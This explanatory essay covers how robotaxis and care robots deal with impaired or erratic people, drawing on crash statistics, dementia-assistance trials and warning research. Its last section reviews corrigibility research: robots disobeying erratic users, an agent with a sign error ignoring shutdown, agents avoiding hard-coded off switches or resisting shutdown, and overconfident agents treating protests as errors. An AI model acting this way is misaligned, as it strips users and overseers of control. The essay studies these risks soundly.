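The best recent comparison of driverless Waymos with human drivers comes from outside the company. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared their crash rates in the same four urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways. In those years Waymo had to report even trivial bumps to the regulator, whereas people often don't call the police after a minor crash, so the researchers read the description of every incident and kept only those that a reasonable person might have reported. That left Waymo with 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers.

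| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 32% (25–40%) |
| Ran into the car in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 9% (2–37%) |
| Was hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 60% (35–103%) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 0.46 | 1.18 | 39% (26–59%) |
| Head-on | 0.06 | 0.13 | 45% (14–138%) |
| With a pedestrian | 0.02 | 0.08 | 24% (3–169%) |
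| With a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 119% (38–369%) |

The two rows on rear-end crashes count only those between two vehicles. The third row addresses the worry that a cautious car gets hit from behind more often. Other drivers rear-ended Waymos 13 times, 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers. The interval just includes no difference, but a large increase is very unlikely. The row includes rear-end crashes of every cause, so it can't show what happens when a Waymo brakes for somebody erratic.

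The overall figure is even harder to apply to erratic people. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human rate includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president making a similar point. Some of Waymo's advantage therefore comes from never driving drunk, and that part doesn't measure how well it avoids drunk drivers. Alcohol can't explain most of the gap, since the institute attributes a quarter of crash deaths to it and it surely accounts for a smaller share of minor crashes. Distraction may explain much more.

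The study also doesn't record whether the other person was drunk, ill or confused. The closest it comes is the researchers' judgement that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 crashes. In most of the crashes, therefore, somebody else did something wrong and the Waymo either failed to get out of the way or had no chance to. Crash counts can't separate those two possibilities, because they leave out every encounter that ended well. The rows for pedestrians and cyclists are based on one crash and three crashes, so they show almost nothing either way.

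Waymo's advantage also varied a lot by place. Its crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and the rates were about equal in Austin, where Waymo had just two crashes. In its own published comparison, Waymo reports 0.02 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.22. That difference is impressive, but it combines the same two advantages.

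### The child in Santa Monica

The collision between a Waymo car and a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how much depends on what a car does before anything surprising happens. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her, and that a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14.

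The claim is plausible because it requires only a small difference in response time. With hard braking at 8 m/s², a car takes about two metres more to slow from 17 to 6 mph than to slow from 17 to 14. At 17 mph, it covers two metres in about a quarter of a second. Software could easily respond that much sooner than a person.

The objection is that a careful driver would have been driving slower than 17 mph there. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the elementary school. It turned the corner and drove past five cars queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 12 metres earlier.

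The difference between 17 and 15 mph turns out to matter a great deal. The distance a car needs for braking depends on the difference between the squares of its speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, whatever the strength of the brakes, and stopping completely from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. So if the Waymo had been doing 15 mph at the same spot and had braked just as hard, it would have stopped before it reached her. Anything below about 16 mph would have been enough. (Waymo's speeds are approximate, so the threshold is too.)

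An attentive human would have responded later than the Waymo did, and so would have had to drive a little slower to avoid hitting the girl. If the human took between half a second and a second to respond and also braked at 8 m/s², they would have missed her at speeds up to 13 or 14 mph. Waymo's comparison seems to assume that the human was also driving at 17 mph. If so, it measures only how well the car reacted.

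The Waymo's speed of 17 mph was well under the limit, and many human drivers would have gone faster. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that, according to the police, the girl crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard. But children getting out of cars near a school at half past eight in the morning are among the easiest erratic people to anticipate, and detectors tend to find children less reliably than adults. Driving 100 metres at 13 mph instead of 17 takes four seconds longer, which seems well worth it for a car passing a school at drop-off time.

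The investigations have not settled the matter. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the regulator's inquiry, covers whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, as well as its speed in and around school zones and what it did after the impact. The NTSB's findings, published on 3 March, do not name a cause. They correct NHTSA's description of the SUV as double-parked, since the video showed it waiting in the queue. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that this was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, according to federal records.

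Waymo's new reference driver, ReD, might answer the objection. Waymo (2026) says it can also represent how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether, whereas NIEON focuses on when a person reacts. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind ReD. The model builds on earlier work about how drivers cope with blocked views, which is the skill in question in Santa Monica. But the paper tests it on three sudden conflicts between cars, in which a car ahead brakes, an oncoming car cuts across, or a car fails to give way at a junction. The model closely matched human behaviour in those conflicts, but a more useful test here would be what speed it chooses beside a queue of cars at a school.

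The model also shows how a careful driver might treat the weaving car. It assumes other drivers will follow the rules until one of them breaks a rule, and then it considers rule-breaking paths for that driver too. Without that initial assumption, it would brake for every oncoming car. However, it judges each path against the other car's current position, so it seems to treat a driver who has drifted and come back as rule-abiding again immediately. A good human driver would stay cautious for longer.

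### People who exploit a machine that gives way

An agent that always gives way is easy to stop on purpose. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, which mostly wasted the companies' time. In 2024, two men in the same city used a Waymo's caution towards people outside it to trap its passenger, standing in front of the car and pestering her for her phone number.

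Drivers can do something similar. Schwall and colleagues report just one event in which a Waymo ran into the back of another car, and the contact happened only in simulation, at 1 mph. They thought the other driver's behaviour looked antagonistic, because the car had swerved in front of the Waymo and braked hard for no visible reason. The Waymo would have had to brake whatever the driver's motive.

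Human drivers are partly protected from people stepping in front of them because nobody can be sure that a driver has seen them or will stop. A developer could imitate this by making a machine yield less often, or by letting it creep forward when it judges that someone is bluffing. But a bluff and a lapse can look the same. A linen robot that kept pushing forward when visitors' children blocked it would sooner or later do the same to a resident with dementia who had stopped in front of it for no obvious reason. Once somebody is in the way, the robot has to keep yielding, so any protection against abuse has to come earlier.

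Brščić and colleagues reported in 2015 that children in a Japanese shopping mall persistently blocked a robot's way, and that some insulted, kicked or punched it. They used their observations to build a statistical model of when abuse was likely to start, and combined it with a simulation of how pedestrians move. When the predicted risk was high, the robot left before any abuse began and headed for places with adults. In trials in the mall, this reduced the abuse.

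The robot never had to decide whether a particular child was malicious, and if it left a child who was only curious, the child merely lost its company. Leaving early is therefore much safer than pushing back. But a robot that leaves whenever children gather is not much use to families. Similarly, if a robotaxi company steered its cars away from streets where people often block them, everybody who lives there would lose the service because of a few neighbours. Leaving also works only while there is a way out. A robotaxi with one man in front of it and another behind can only keep its doors locked and call for help.

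## Warning the person and calling for help

Keeping its distance stops the agent from hurting people, but doesn't protect them from stairs, hot stoves or other cars. A warning can help with those dangers, and it leaves the decision to the person. It works only if the person notices it, understands it and acts on it in time, so its chance of working is the product of the chances of each step. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, the warning works 73% of the time. In an invented example where alcohol lowers the three chances to 80%, 70% and 50%, it works 28% of the time.

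A deaf person won't notice a horn but may react to a flashing light as well as anyone. Someone with dementia may not understand a beep, or may forget it before acting on it. Alcohol makes people less reliable at noticing, understanding and reacting to a warning, and a drunk person may react late and lurch in the wrong direction. People who panic may understand the warning and still freeze. Making a warning louder only helps people notice it, and may make panic worse.

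The agent therefore has to leave itself enough room to act if the warning fails. Suppose a woman is standing in the road 40 metres ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 10 m/s. With a half-second response and braking at 4 m/s², the taxi needs 17.5 metres to stop. It can sound its horn and watch her for 2.25 seconds, but then it must brake even if she seems about to move. Slowing down while sounding the horn is better, because it gives her longer to react.

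### Horns, lights and displays

A pedestrian who hears a horn knows that something is wrong but not what to do. Several companies and laboratories have therefore tried lights, text and speech on the outside of cars. Sighted adults seem to manage without them. *Evaluation of Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication Displays for Autonomous Vehicles* (Clamann, Aubert and Cummings, 2017) tested displays on 50 people and found that participants mostly relied on familiar cues, such as how far away the vehicle was.

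Once people trust a display, a mistaken signal becomes dangerous. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues had 60 people make 50 crossings each in a simulator. The car gave way whenever its display came on, except in two trials, when it kept going. In the first of those, 35% of people walked into the road. A person with dementia might be even less likely to check whether the car is actually slowing down, though such experiments rarely include people with dementia or people who have been drinking.

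Blind pedestrians need sound, which is why US rules require electric cars to emit a noise at low speeds. *Towards Inclusive External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles for Pedestrians with Vision Impairments* (Colley, Walch and colleagues, 2020) tested spoken and other messages in virtual reality with 33 people, eight of them visually impaired. People understood more, and with less effort, when every relevant vehicle communicated. If only one robotaxi communicates and it announces "you can cross", it may send a blind man in front of a silent car in the next lane. Announcing "I am stopping" is safer because it describes only what the robotaxi is doing.

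Children are worse than adults at noticing that a car is approaching from its growing size. Wann, Poulter and Purcell (2011), in *Reduced Sensitivity to Visual Looming Inflates the Risk Posed by Speeding Vehicles When Children Try to Cross the Road*, found that primary-school children could not reliably detect a car approaching faster than about 20 mph, while most adults could do so at up to 50 mph. Driving slowly therefore probably protects a child more than any warning display.

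### COACH at the sink

An agent in a care home has more time to get a warning right. COACH, a system built in Toronto, guided people with dementia through washing their hands. A camera above the sink tracked their hands and the towel. The software then waited, played a prompt or called a carer. The mildest prompt was a spoken request that used the person's name. The next gave more detail, and the strongest added a video of the step.

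Hoey, Poupart and colleagues (2009), in *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video*, explain how the software estimated the person's state. Besides the stage of the wash, it tracked three things about the person:

- their level of dementia, which it treated as fixed over the eight-week trial;
- how detailed a prompt they would respond to, which could change from day to day;
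- whether they were aware of what they were doing, which could change during a single wash.

The software treated a long pause as evidence that the person was unaware. It also allowed for the effect of its own prompts. If a woman's hands came back from the tap unprompted, she had probably turned the water on. But if they came back just after a prompt to use the soap, she might have followed the prompt before turning the water on.

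COACH chose its actions using a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for planning when the true situation is uncertain. Hoey and colleagues assigned a large reward to a finished wash and penalties to interruptions. The penalty was larger for detailed prompts than for simple ones, larger for any prompt if the person was aware, and larger again for a second prompt in a row. Calling a carer carried a large penalty if the person was aware or responsive. The software scored each action by adding its expected immediate reward to a discounted total of expected later rewards, averaged over everything that was uncertain.

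In a one-step version with invented numbers, a woman has stopped in front of the taps, and a finished wash is worth 20 points. If she is aware, she has a 90% chance of finishing by herself, so waiting is worth 18 points.

| Action | Worth if she is aware | Worth if she is not |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 18 | 2 |
| Prompt | 14 | 9 |
| Call a carer | 6 | 12 |

If the software estimates an 80% chance that she is aware, waiting is worth 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 2 = 14.8 points, a prompt 13 and a call 7.2, so it waits. At 50%, a prompt scores highest, with 11.5 points, and at 10% a call does, with 11.4. The estimate falls the longer she stands still, so the software moves from waiting to prompting to calling without a fixed timetable.

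*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial in which six care-home residents aged 73 to 92 washed their hands once each weekday for eight weeks. A carer helped them as usual for two weeks, then COACH took over for two weeks while the carer watched from the hallway, and the cycle repeated.

Among the five people with moderate dementia, the number of steps completed without the carer rose by 11%, and the carer had to intervene about 60% less often. But two of the five account for nearly all of the drop in interventions, and two others had already needed hardly any help. The sixth participant, who had severe dementia, completed more steps herself with COACH (1.3 out of five, up from 0.4) but needed the carer just as often, about 15 times per wash.

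The software missed 11% of people's errors and prompted them in 26% of the cases where they were doing fine. Because people were usually doing fine, the 26% rate meant that 152 of its 299 prompts were wrong. Participants ignored 85% of all prompts. They completed the step after only 30 of the 147 correct prompts, or about a third of the time if the woman with severe dementia is excluded.

Most of COACH's wrong prompts told people to use the soap, often while they were drying their hands. The designers had made the software grow less confident over time that the wash was finished, so that it could recover from a mistake. As a result, it wrongly prompted people who dried their hands slowly. One woman asked what she had done and then told COACH to shut up. When people obeyed a wrong prompt, they went back a step, got confused and usually needed the carer's help.

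Another woman regularly skipped the soap. When COACH prompted her, she often replied, "No thank you, I don't want to", though she responded to a human carer. She had evidently noticed and understood the prompt, so a clearer one would not have helped. Whether anyone should press her to use soap depends partly on her capacity to make that decision.

COACH did have one advantage over people in that it waited longer than most carers would have, and participants sometimes carried on correctly after a long pause. *Design principles to Increase Technology Self-efficacy for Older Australians* (2026) likewise recommends giving people with mild cognitive impairment enough time to read and act, using unthreatening words, and not taking over their tasks.

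### Better prompts, and the harder problem of when to give them

Cannings, Brookman and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia*, later tested nine combinations of sound and picture as prompts for 11 people with dementia at home. Spoken instructions worked better than symbolic sounds or silence, which suggests that the linen robot's beep may be less effective than speech. The type of picture made no significant difference. Carers rated prompts as useful in 74% to 81% of trials for people with mild to moderate dementia, but in only 37% for those with severe dementia. In a later experiment, people often still needed a carer to get them started.

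Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (2025), in *Assist-As-Needed*, gave a robot a similar range of prompts for taking medicine, from a spoken reminder to leading the person to the bottle. Twelve healthy adults found the bottle in 30 seconds with the robot's guidance, compared with 92 seconds when they searched alone and could ask for spoken hints. They did the guided search second, so practice may have made them faster. Some found the robot's recording buttons confusing, which suggests that a person with dementia should not have to press anything to get help.

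The most prominent recent successor to COACH is CrossSense, a pair of smart glasses with an AI assistant that recognises objects and talks the wearer through everyday tasks. According to Alzheimer Europe, it won the £1 million Longitude Prize on Dementia on 18 March 2026. According to Nesta's *AI smart glasses companion announced as winner*, the assistant learns the wearer's routines and adapts as the dementia progresses, and its makers plan to sell it from early 2027. Big Issue reports a test with 23 people with dementia and their carers. Those with dementia named 46% of household items correctly without the glasses, 82% with them and 78% an hour after taking them off. The gain is large, but it is easier to help someone name objects than to notice that they have missed a step, such as filling the kettle.

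Noticing such errors is still hard for software. *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) generated 20,000 household tasks as sequences of actions, many with the kinds of error that people with brain injuries or dementia make. A monitor sees the actions one at a time and has to report an error at the step where it becomes visible. On a sample of 60 tasks, human judges did this in 73% of the tasks with errors and raised false alarms in 17% of the correct ones. The better language models, since overtaken by newer ones, caught the error in 42% to 50% of the tasks with errors and raised false alarms in 30% to 77% of the correct ones.

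The most common error, leaving out a step such as stirring the coffee, is hard to catch in time because the person might still do it until they declare the task finished. An early reminder will therefore often be unnecessary, but a monitor that waits to be certain can only remind them after they say they have finished. That delay is fine for coffee but may not be for a stove. Wang and colleagues recommend setting the threshold for reminders with users and carers. Their monitors received a perfect list of actions, which no camera in a real kitchen can supply.

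### Alarms that people learn to ignore

Suppose a person makes an error in one of every ten household tasks. Over 100 tasks, a monitor as good as the human judges would catch about seven of the ten errors and raise about 15 false alarms in the other 90 tasks, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. If a language model caught half the errors and raised false alarms in 30% of the correct tasks, 27 of its 32 alarms would be false.

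People quickly adjust to unreliable alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found that about nine people in ten responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were right. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it meant they also ignored some real alarms. Drivers can also switch a warning off, even a lane warning, which could help drowsy drivers more than most. When IIHS researchers checked nearly 1,000 cars at dealerships in the 2010s, front crash prevention was on in more than 90% of them, but lane-keeping systems were on in only about half.

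Vibration or pressure can reach a driver who is watching a film, but a stronger signal has drawbacks. Gowda, Sibi and colleagues (2015), in *Nudge*, drove 35 people, on average 24 years old, around real streets in a car that seemed to drive itself. Participants had to guess what the car would do next, and about three seconds before each manoeuvre some of them felt a vibrating backrest, a tilting floor or air pads that pushed their shoulders. The floor gave the fastest responses and the vibration the slowest. The shoulder pads gave the most accurate responses but were uncomfortable and made some people angry. It was a small pilot study, and people without any device also guessed many manoeuvres early, from the road and the car's motion. A sudden push might harm a frail passenger.

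A warning system can adapt to the driver and the situation, for example by staying silent while the driver is already looking at the hazard. In *RegulAR* (2026), a study of headset guidance for practical tasks, some users wanted continuous support and others wanted less. Letting people choose how much they get is reasonable for minor errors, but no one should be able to silence the only warning of a danger to others.

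### When a question changes the answer

To find out whether a warning has worked, an assistant that can talk may ask the person. Feng argues that asking changes the behaviour the assistant is trying to measure. In the earlier roadworks example, the car had asked the driver to look up, so the driver's glance was weaker evidence than an unprompted one would have been.

A driver's glance at the road is weaker evidence that they understand the situation ahead if the assistant has just asked them to look. Suppose the assistant starts out 50% sure that the driver understands. If 80% of drivers who understand would glance at the road unprompted, and 20% of those who don't, a glance raises the estimate to 80%. After a request to look, 95% of those who understand might glance, and 85% of those who don't, so a glance raises the estimate only to 53%. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would detect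 both kinds of glance equally accurately, but software trained on unprompted glances would greatly overestimate the chance that a prompted driver understands.

The assistant could check the driver's understanding by asking which lane is open, since the driver can't answer that correctly just by complying. But at 20 m/s, the car travels 80 metres during a four-second exchange, which also takes some of the attention the driver needs for the road. Feng proposes asking only when the answer would help the driving decision enough to justify the time and attention. The car also needs a safe plan in case the driver answers vaguely or not at all. Even a correct answer shows only that the driver has understood. A drunk driver might name the open lane and still steer badly, and the abilities to look, understand and steer return at different speeds.

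This also makes it hard to learn from experience which warnings work. If an assistant tends to speak when the road is easy or the driver is responsive, its prompts will look more effective than they are. Feng therefore wants researchers to record when an assistant stayed silent as well as when it spoke, and to test driver models with styles of questioning that are new to them. These arguments draw on earlier studies, and nobody has yet shown how large the effect is in real takeovers. COACH applies the remedy on a small scale in how it treats hands returning from the tap.

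### Whom to call, and what to tell them

When the person can't respond, the agent has to warn whoever can help soonest without making things worse.

| Whom to alert | When | What to tell them | Cost of a mistaken call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carer | Prompts have failed and there is time to wait | The task, the step and what the agent has tried | Intrusion on the person; a carer who stops answering |
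| Remote operator | The agent is stuck or can't interpret the scene | Live view, and what the agent will do if nobody answers | Strangers watch the person; delay |
| Ambulance | Someone has collapsed, is having a seizure or can't be roused | Exact place, breathing, responses and how long it has lasted | An ambulance is missing elsewhere |
| Police | Someone is endangering others and the agent can't stop it | Vehicle, position, direction and observed movements | Officers confront someone who is ill |

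An agent that calls for help still needs to respond itself, because help may not arrive in time. COACH's carer was standing in the hallway, but a daughter at work may be an hour away. A weaving car travelling at 20 m/s covers 1.2 kilometres in the minute the agent takes to describe it.

The message should report what the agent observed, without a diagnosis. Most of the weaving drivers in the earlier example were sober, so reporting a "drunk driver" would usually have been wrong. "Silver car, northbound, crossed the centre line three times" is true whatever the cause, and the dispatcher can add that illness is possible.

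Labelling a person incorrectly can be dangerous. In 2020, shop staff in Loveland, Colorado, reported a 73-year-old woman with dementia who had walked out with about $14 of unpaid goods, and the police officer who arrested her broke her arm. The staff were right that she hadn't paid, but calling a carer would have been much better. When a confused resident is endangering nobody, calling the police should be close to the last choice.

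When a passenger is silent, a robotaxi can easily call for help that isn't needed or fail to call when it is. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport agencies told the state regulator that Cruise, then a robotaxi company, had called 911 three times about unresponsive passengers who turned out to be asleep. A passenger with very low blood sugar may look the same. The taxi can stop somewhere safe, raise the lights, speak loudly and connect a remote operator before anyone calls an ambulance. These checks should take a minute or so, and the operator should skip them if the passenger is having a seizure or struggling to breathe.

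Calling a carer reduces a person's privacy even when the call is warranted. Hoey and colleagues point out that COACH could report its running estimate of a person's dementia to carers, though the estimate measured only how independently the person washed their hands. Someone who agreed to receive help with handwashing has not necessarily agreed to have that estimate shared. Wang and colleagues call for informed consent to monitoring at home, including from people whose capacity to consent may change, and for the person to control what the system records. A system does not need to send a carer a video of the kitchen to report that the stove is still on.

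## When to follow an impaired person's wishes and when to overrule them

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board, it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. The car has a fairly clear goal, which is to drive safely to the school. The toddler might press the switch for any reason, and if something were wrong with the driving, she probably wouldn't understand what. The argument depends on her limited reasoning, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't extend it to adults with physical disabilities.

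Drunk passengers and residents with dementia fall between the toddler and a clear-headed adult. They get some things wrong, but they know things the agent doesn't, such as whether they feel sick.

### When asking pays

The off-switch game has one robot and one person. The robot can carry out its plan at once, propose it and let the person stop it, or switch itself off. It aims only to do what is good for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. The person knows, but can't describe it completely.

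Suppose the plan has a 90% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. Asking a person who never errs is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, because they approve the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking such a person is never worse than the alternatives, however confident the robot is.

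Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended this to people who make mistakes of any kind. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε, then

value of asking = 0.9 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 20 × ε = 9 − 11ε

This is more than 7 as long as ε is below 2/11, or about 18%. If the person errs more often than that, the robot does better on average by not asking.

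The limit changes if the robot is less sure of its plan. If the plan has only a 0.6 probability of being good, acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2, so the best alternative to asking is doing nothing, which is worth 0. Asking is worth 6 − 14ε, so it is better than doing nothing as long as the person errs less than about 43% of the time.

| How often the person errs | Value of asking, plan 90% likely to be good | Value of asking, plan 60% likely to be good |
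|---|---|---|
| Never | 9 | 6 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| 30% | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −1 |
| *Best option without asking* | *7 (act)* | *0 (do nothing)* |

The kind of mistake a person tends to make matters as well as how often they make mistakes. If the plan is 90% likely to be good, asking someone who always says yes is worth 7, the same as acting at once, while asking someone who always says no is worth 0. Neither person's answer contains any information about the plan. A person in a manic state may be close to always saying yes, and a frightened resident close to always saying no.

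Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the noisily rational model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. Their formula divides the plan's value by β, whereas the formula for predicting movement multiplied by it, so here a higher β means more mistakes. At a β of 5, a person wrongly refuses the +10 plan 12% of the time but wrongly approves the −20 plan only 2% of the time. This pattern is reasonable for a busy adult, but drink can make people careless when the stakes are high. The version by Wängberg and colleagues can represent such people because it allows separate error rates for good and bad plans.

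In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a robot learns a person's preferences, such as how much butter they like in a risotto, from the choices they make. The person sometimes chooses wrongly between similar options. Even then, the robot has a reason to leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

Making the agent doubt everything doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies achieves less for the person, especially when it has many options. A robot that asked a resident to approve every step of fetching a glass of water would be little help to her.

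### Obeying imperfect orders

The off-switch game covers a single decision, but a care robot may take orders from the same resident for years. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives an order at every step and a robot that may follow it or do something else. It compares a robot that always obeys with one that uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then does whatever best fits that estimate.

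If a resident has asked for tea on thirty afternoons and today asks for coffee, a robot that infers her preferences from all her requests may conclude that she misspoke and bring tea. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that makes the best use of a correct model of the person does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the first also always obeys, which is the best policy only when the person never errs.

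The result is uncomfortable for anyone with an impairment because, in the long run, the robot gains most by disobeying the people who err most. It also learns more slowly from them, since their orders are less reliable evidence of what they want. Once it has learned their wishes perfectly, it follows an order only if it would have chosen the same action anyway.

All this assumes that the robot's model is correct, and Milli and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't. In their simulations, the person chose among ten actions and cared about ten features of each. When the robot's model included extra features that didn't matter to the person, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. When the model left out features that did matter, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

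Suppose a resident refuses a pill because it makes her dizzy, but the robot's model doesn't include dizziness. The robot will record each refusal as a mistake even though she has a good reason, so she will seem more impaired the more consistently she refuses.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect when a robot's model of a person's wishes is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one separately, looks for a set of wishes that would make it the best choice. Almost any order has such a set, so if the robot can't find one for many of them, its model is probably incomplete and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results when features were missing from the model and did not worsen them when none were.

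A trial period of obedience is safe only if the orders are fairly harmless, so a developer should arrange it while the user is well. Ten orders from a manic user could empty a bank account. Milli and colleagues also show that one way of estimating a person's wishes gives the same results even if the robot misjudges how erratic the person is. But their proof assumes that the person is equally erratic throughout, so it doesn't cover someone who is sober at six and drunk at eleven.

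"Should Robots be Obedient?" (2017) concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience for now. AI has become far more capable since then, but a more capable agent can still lack a fact that only the user knows.

### An agent that trusts itself too much

The main objection to this approach is that whether the agent has to listen depends on two estimates it makes itself: how likely its plan is to be good and how often the person errs. An overconfident agent could therefore justify overruling people. Their protests might not correct it, because it could count every protest as another error.

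Suppose an agent acts without asking because it believes that its plan is 90% likely to be good and that the person errs 30% of the time. If the person really errs only 10% of the time, the agent gets 7 points on average, slightly less than the 7.9 it would have got by asking. If the plan is also only 60% likely to be good, the agent loses 2 points on average, when asking would have gained it 4.6. In this example, overconfidence about the plan does much more damage than underestimating the person.

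*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs a case in which an agent ignores an order to shut down because of a programming error. CIRL, the theory behind the off-switch game, models a robot that learns a person's goals while helping them. In Carey's case, the agent has a 10% chance of a wrong sign in its measure of what is good. A risky action is worth +2 to the person half the time and −50 the other half. The faulty agent counts the −50 as +54, so it prefers the risky action whatever the person says. This leads to a loss of 50 points in 5% of cases, or 2.5 points on average. The person can't make up for that, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

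*Human Control* (2023) likewise notes that such agents may ignore people they consider less rational, or act on wrong initial assumptions. Both problems can occur at once when a person is impaired.

One option is to give people fixed rights to stop the agent, which it must respect regardless of its own estimates. In Carey's example, a hard-coded shutdown lets the person choose a cautious strategy worth 0.9 points on average. This safeguard can fail if the agent finds a way to avoid the situation in which the person could stop it. Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't fix this, because an agent that works properly may then switch itself off for the reward.

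*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds people's ability to stop an agent into the agent's own goals. One of these goals is to keep the off switch working. The approach ranks the goals strictly, so doing better at the ordinary task can't make up for disabling the switch. This answers the worry that the agent will argue itself out of obeying. But a shutdown can still be dangerous, for example if a toddler stops a car on a railway crossing.

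A rule that lets an impaired person stop a machine has to specify what the machine does next. A car could pull over at the next safe place, and a care robot could let go and move back. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives another reason to settle this in advance. In its mathematical model, a robot that expects human mistakes asks for confirmation. It also commits to responding to certain commands in a set way, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

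Another response is to let someone else decide. The toddler's parent could hold the off switch and watch the journey by video. If the parent errs 5% of the time, asking them is worth 8.45 points in the first example, minus any loss from the delay. The car's programming errors also don't affect the parent's judgment, although the parent sees only what the car's cameras show.

An outside operator who approves every request provides no check, and one who supervises many vehicles can't study each request. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats how to use limited human attention as a separate problem from learning what people want. It also cites a result that even an agent with the right goals may resist shutdown if it has information that the person lacks. For example, a car might have a good reason not to stop at once if there is a lorry behind it, but a faulty car could also refuse to stop because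 it detects a lorry that isn't there.

### Paternalism, soft and hard

The calculations so far leave out the value of making one's own decisions. Under the 18% limit, an agent would overrule a healthy, sober adult who gets one decision in four wrong. Few people would accept that from a machine, even if its plans were usually better than theirs.

The calculation could also count the control and dignity a person loses when overruled. If that loss is 2 points, acting without asking is worth 5 instead of 7, and the limit on the person's errors rises from 18% to 36%. But this still treats control over one's life as something that a large enough benefit can outweigh. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) rejects that, arguing that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good.

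Mill says anyone may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If it isn't certain that he would fall, Mill thinks others should only warn him, unless he is a child, is delirious, or is too excited or absorbed to think properly.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this into a distinction between soft and hard paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism permits interference when a dangerous choice is substantially involuntary, for example because the person is misinformed or very drunk. It also permits a brief interference to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Hard paternalism permits interference even with informed, voluntary choices. Feinberg defended only the soft form, and he thought that the more dangerous and irreversible a choice is, the more clearly voluntary it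 should have to be.

Feinberg's view suits AI agents fairly well because it lets them pause without first judging the person. It also limits how long they can pause. Once the man at the bridge has shown that he knows it is unsafe and wants to cross anyway, soft paternalism gives no reason to hold him.

*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) proposes something similar for systems that manage data from people's brains. If a user wants to share such data with a company that the system flags as untrustworthy, the system warns the user or suggests a less invasive option, and proceeds once the user shows real understanding. The paper calls this soft paternalism too, but follows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in using "soft" to mean that the method is gentle, whereas Feinberg's soft paternalism can include grabbing somebody by the arm.

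Refusing to help restricts people less than taking control of them. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) illustrates this with guide dogs. A dog that refuses to cross a dangerous street disobeys an order, while one that pulls its handler away from an obstacle briefly controls where they both go. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) shows mathematically that refusing harmful commands can lead the pair to the handler's goal if a safe path exists, and can prevent harm even if none does. It also notes that the safe actions keep changing on a real street.

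A refusal leaves people free only if they have another way to get what they asked for. If a shopping assistant won't order whisky, someone who can walk to a shop can still buy it, but a person who can't leave home may depend entirely on the assistant, so the same refusal comes much closer to controlling them.

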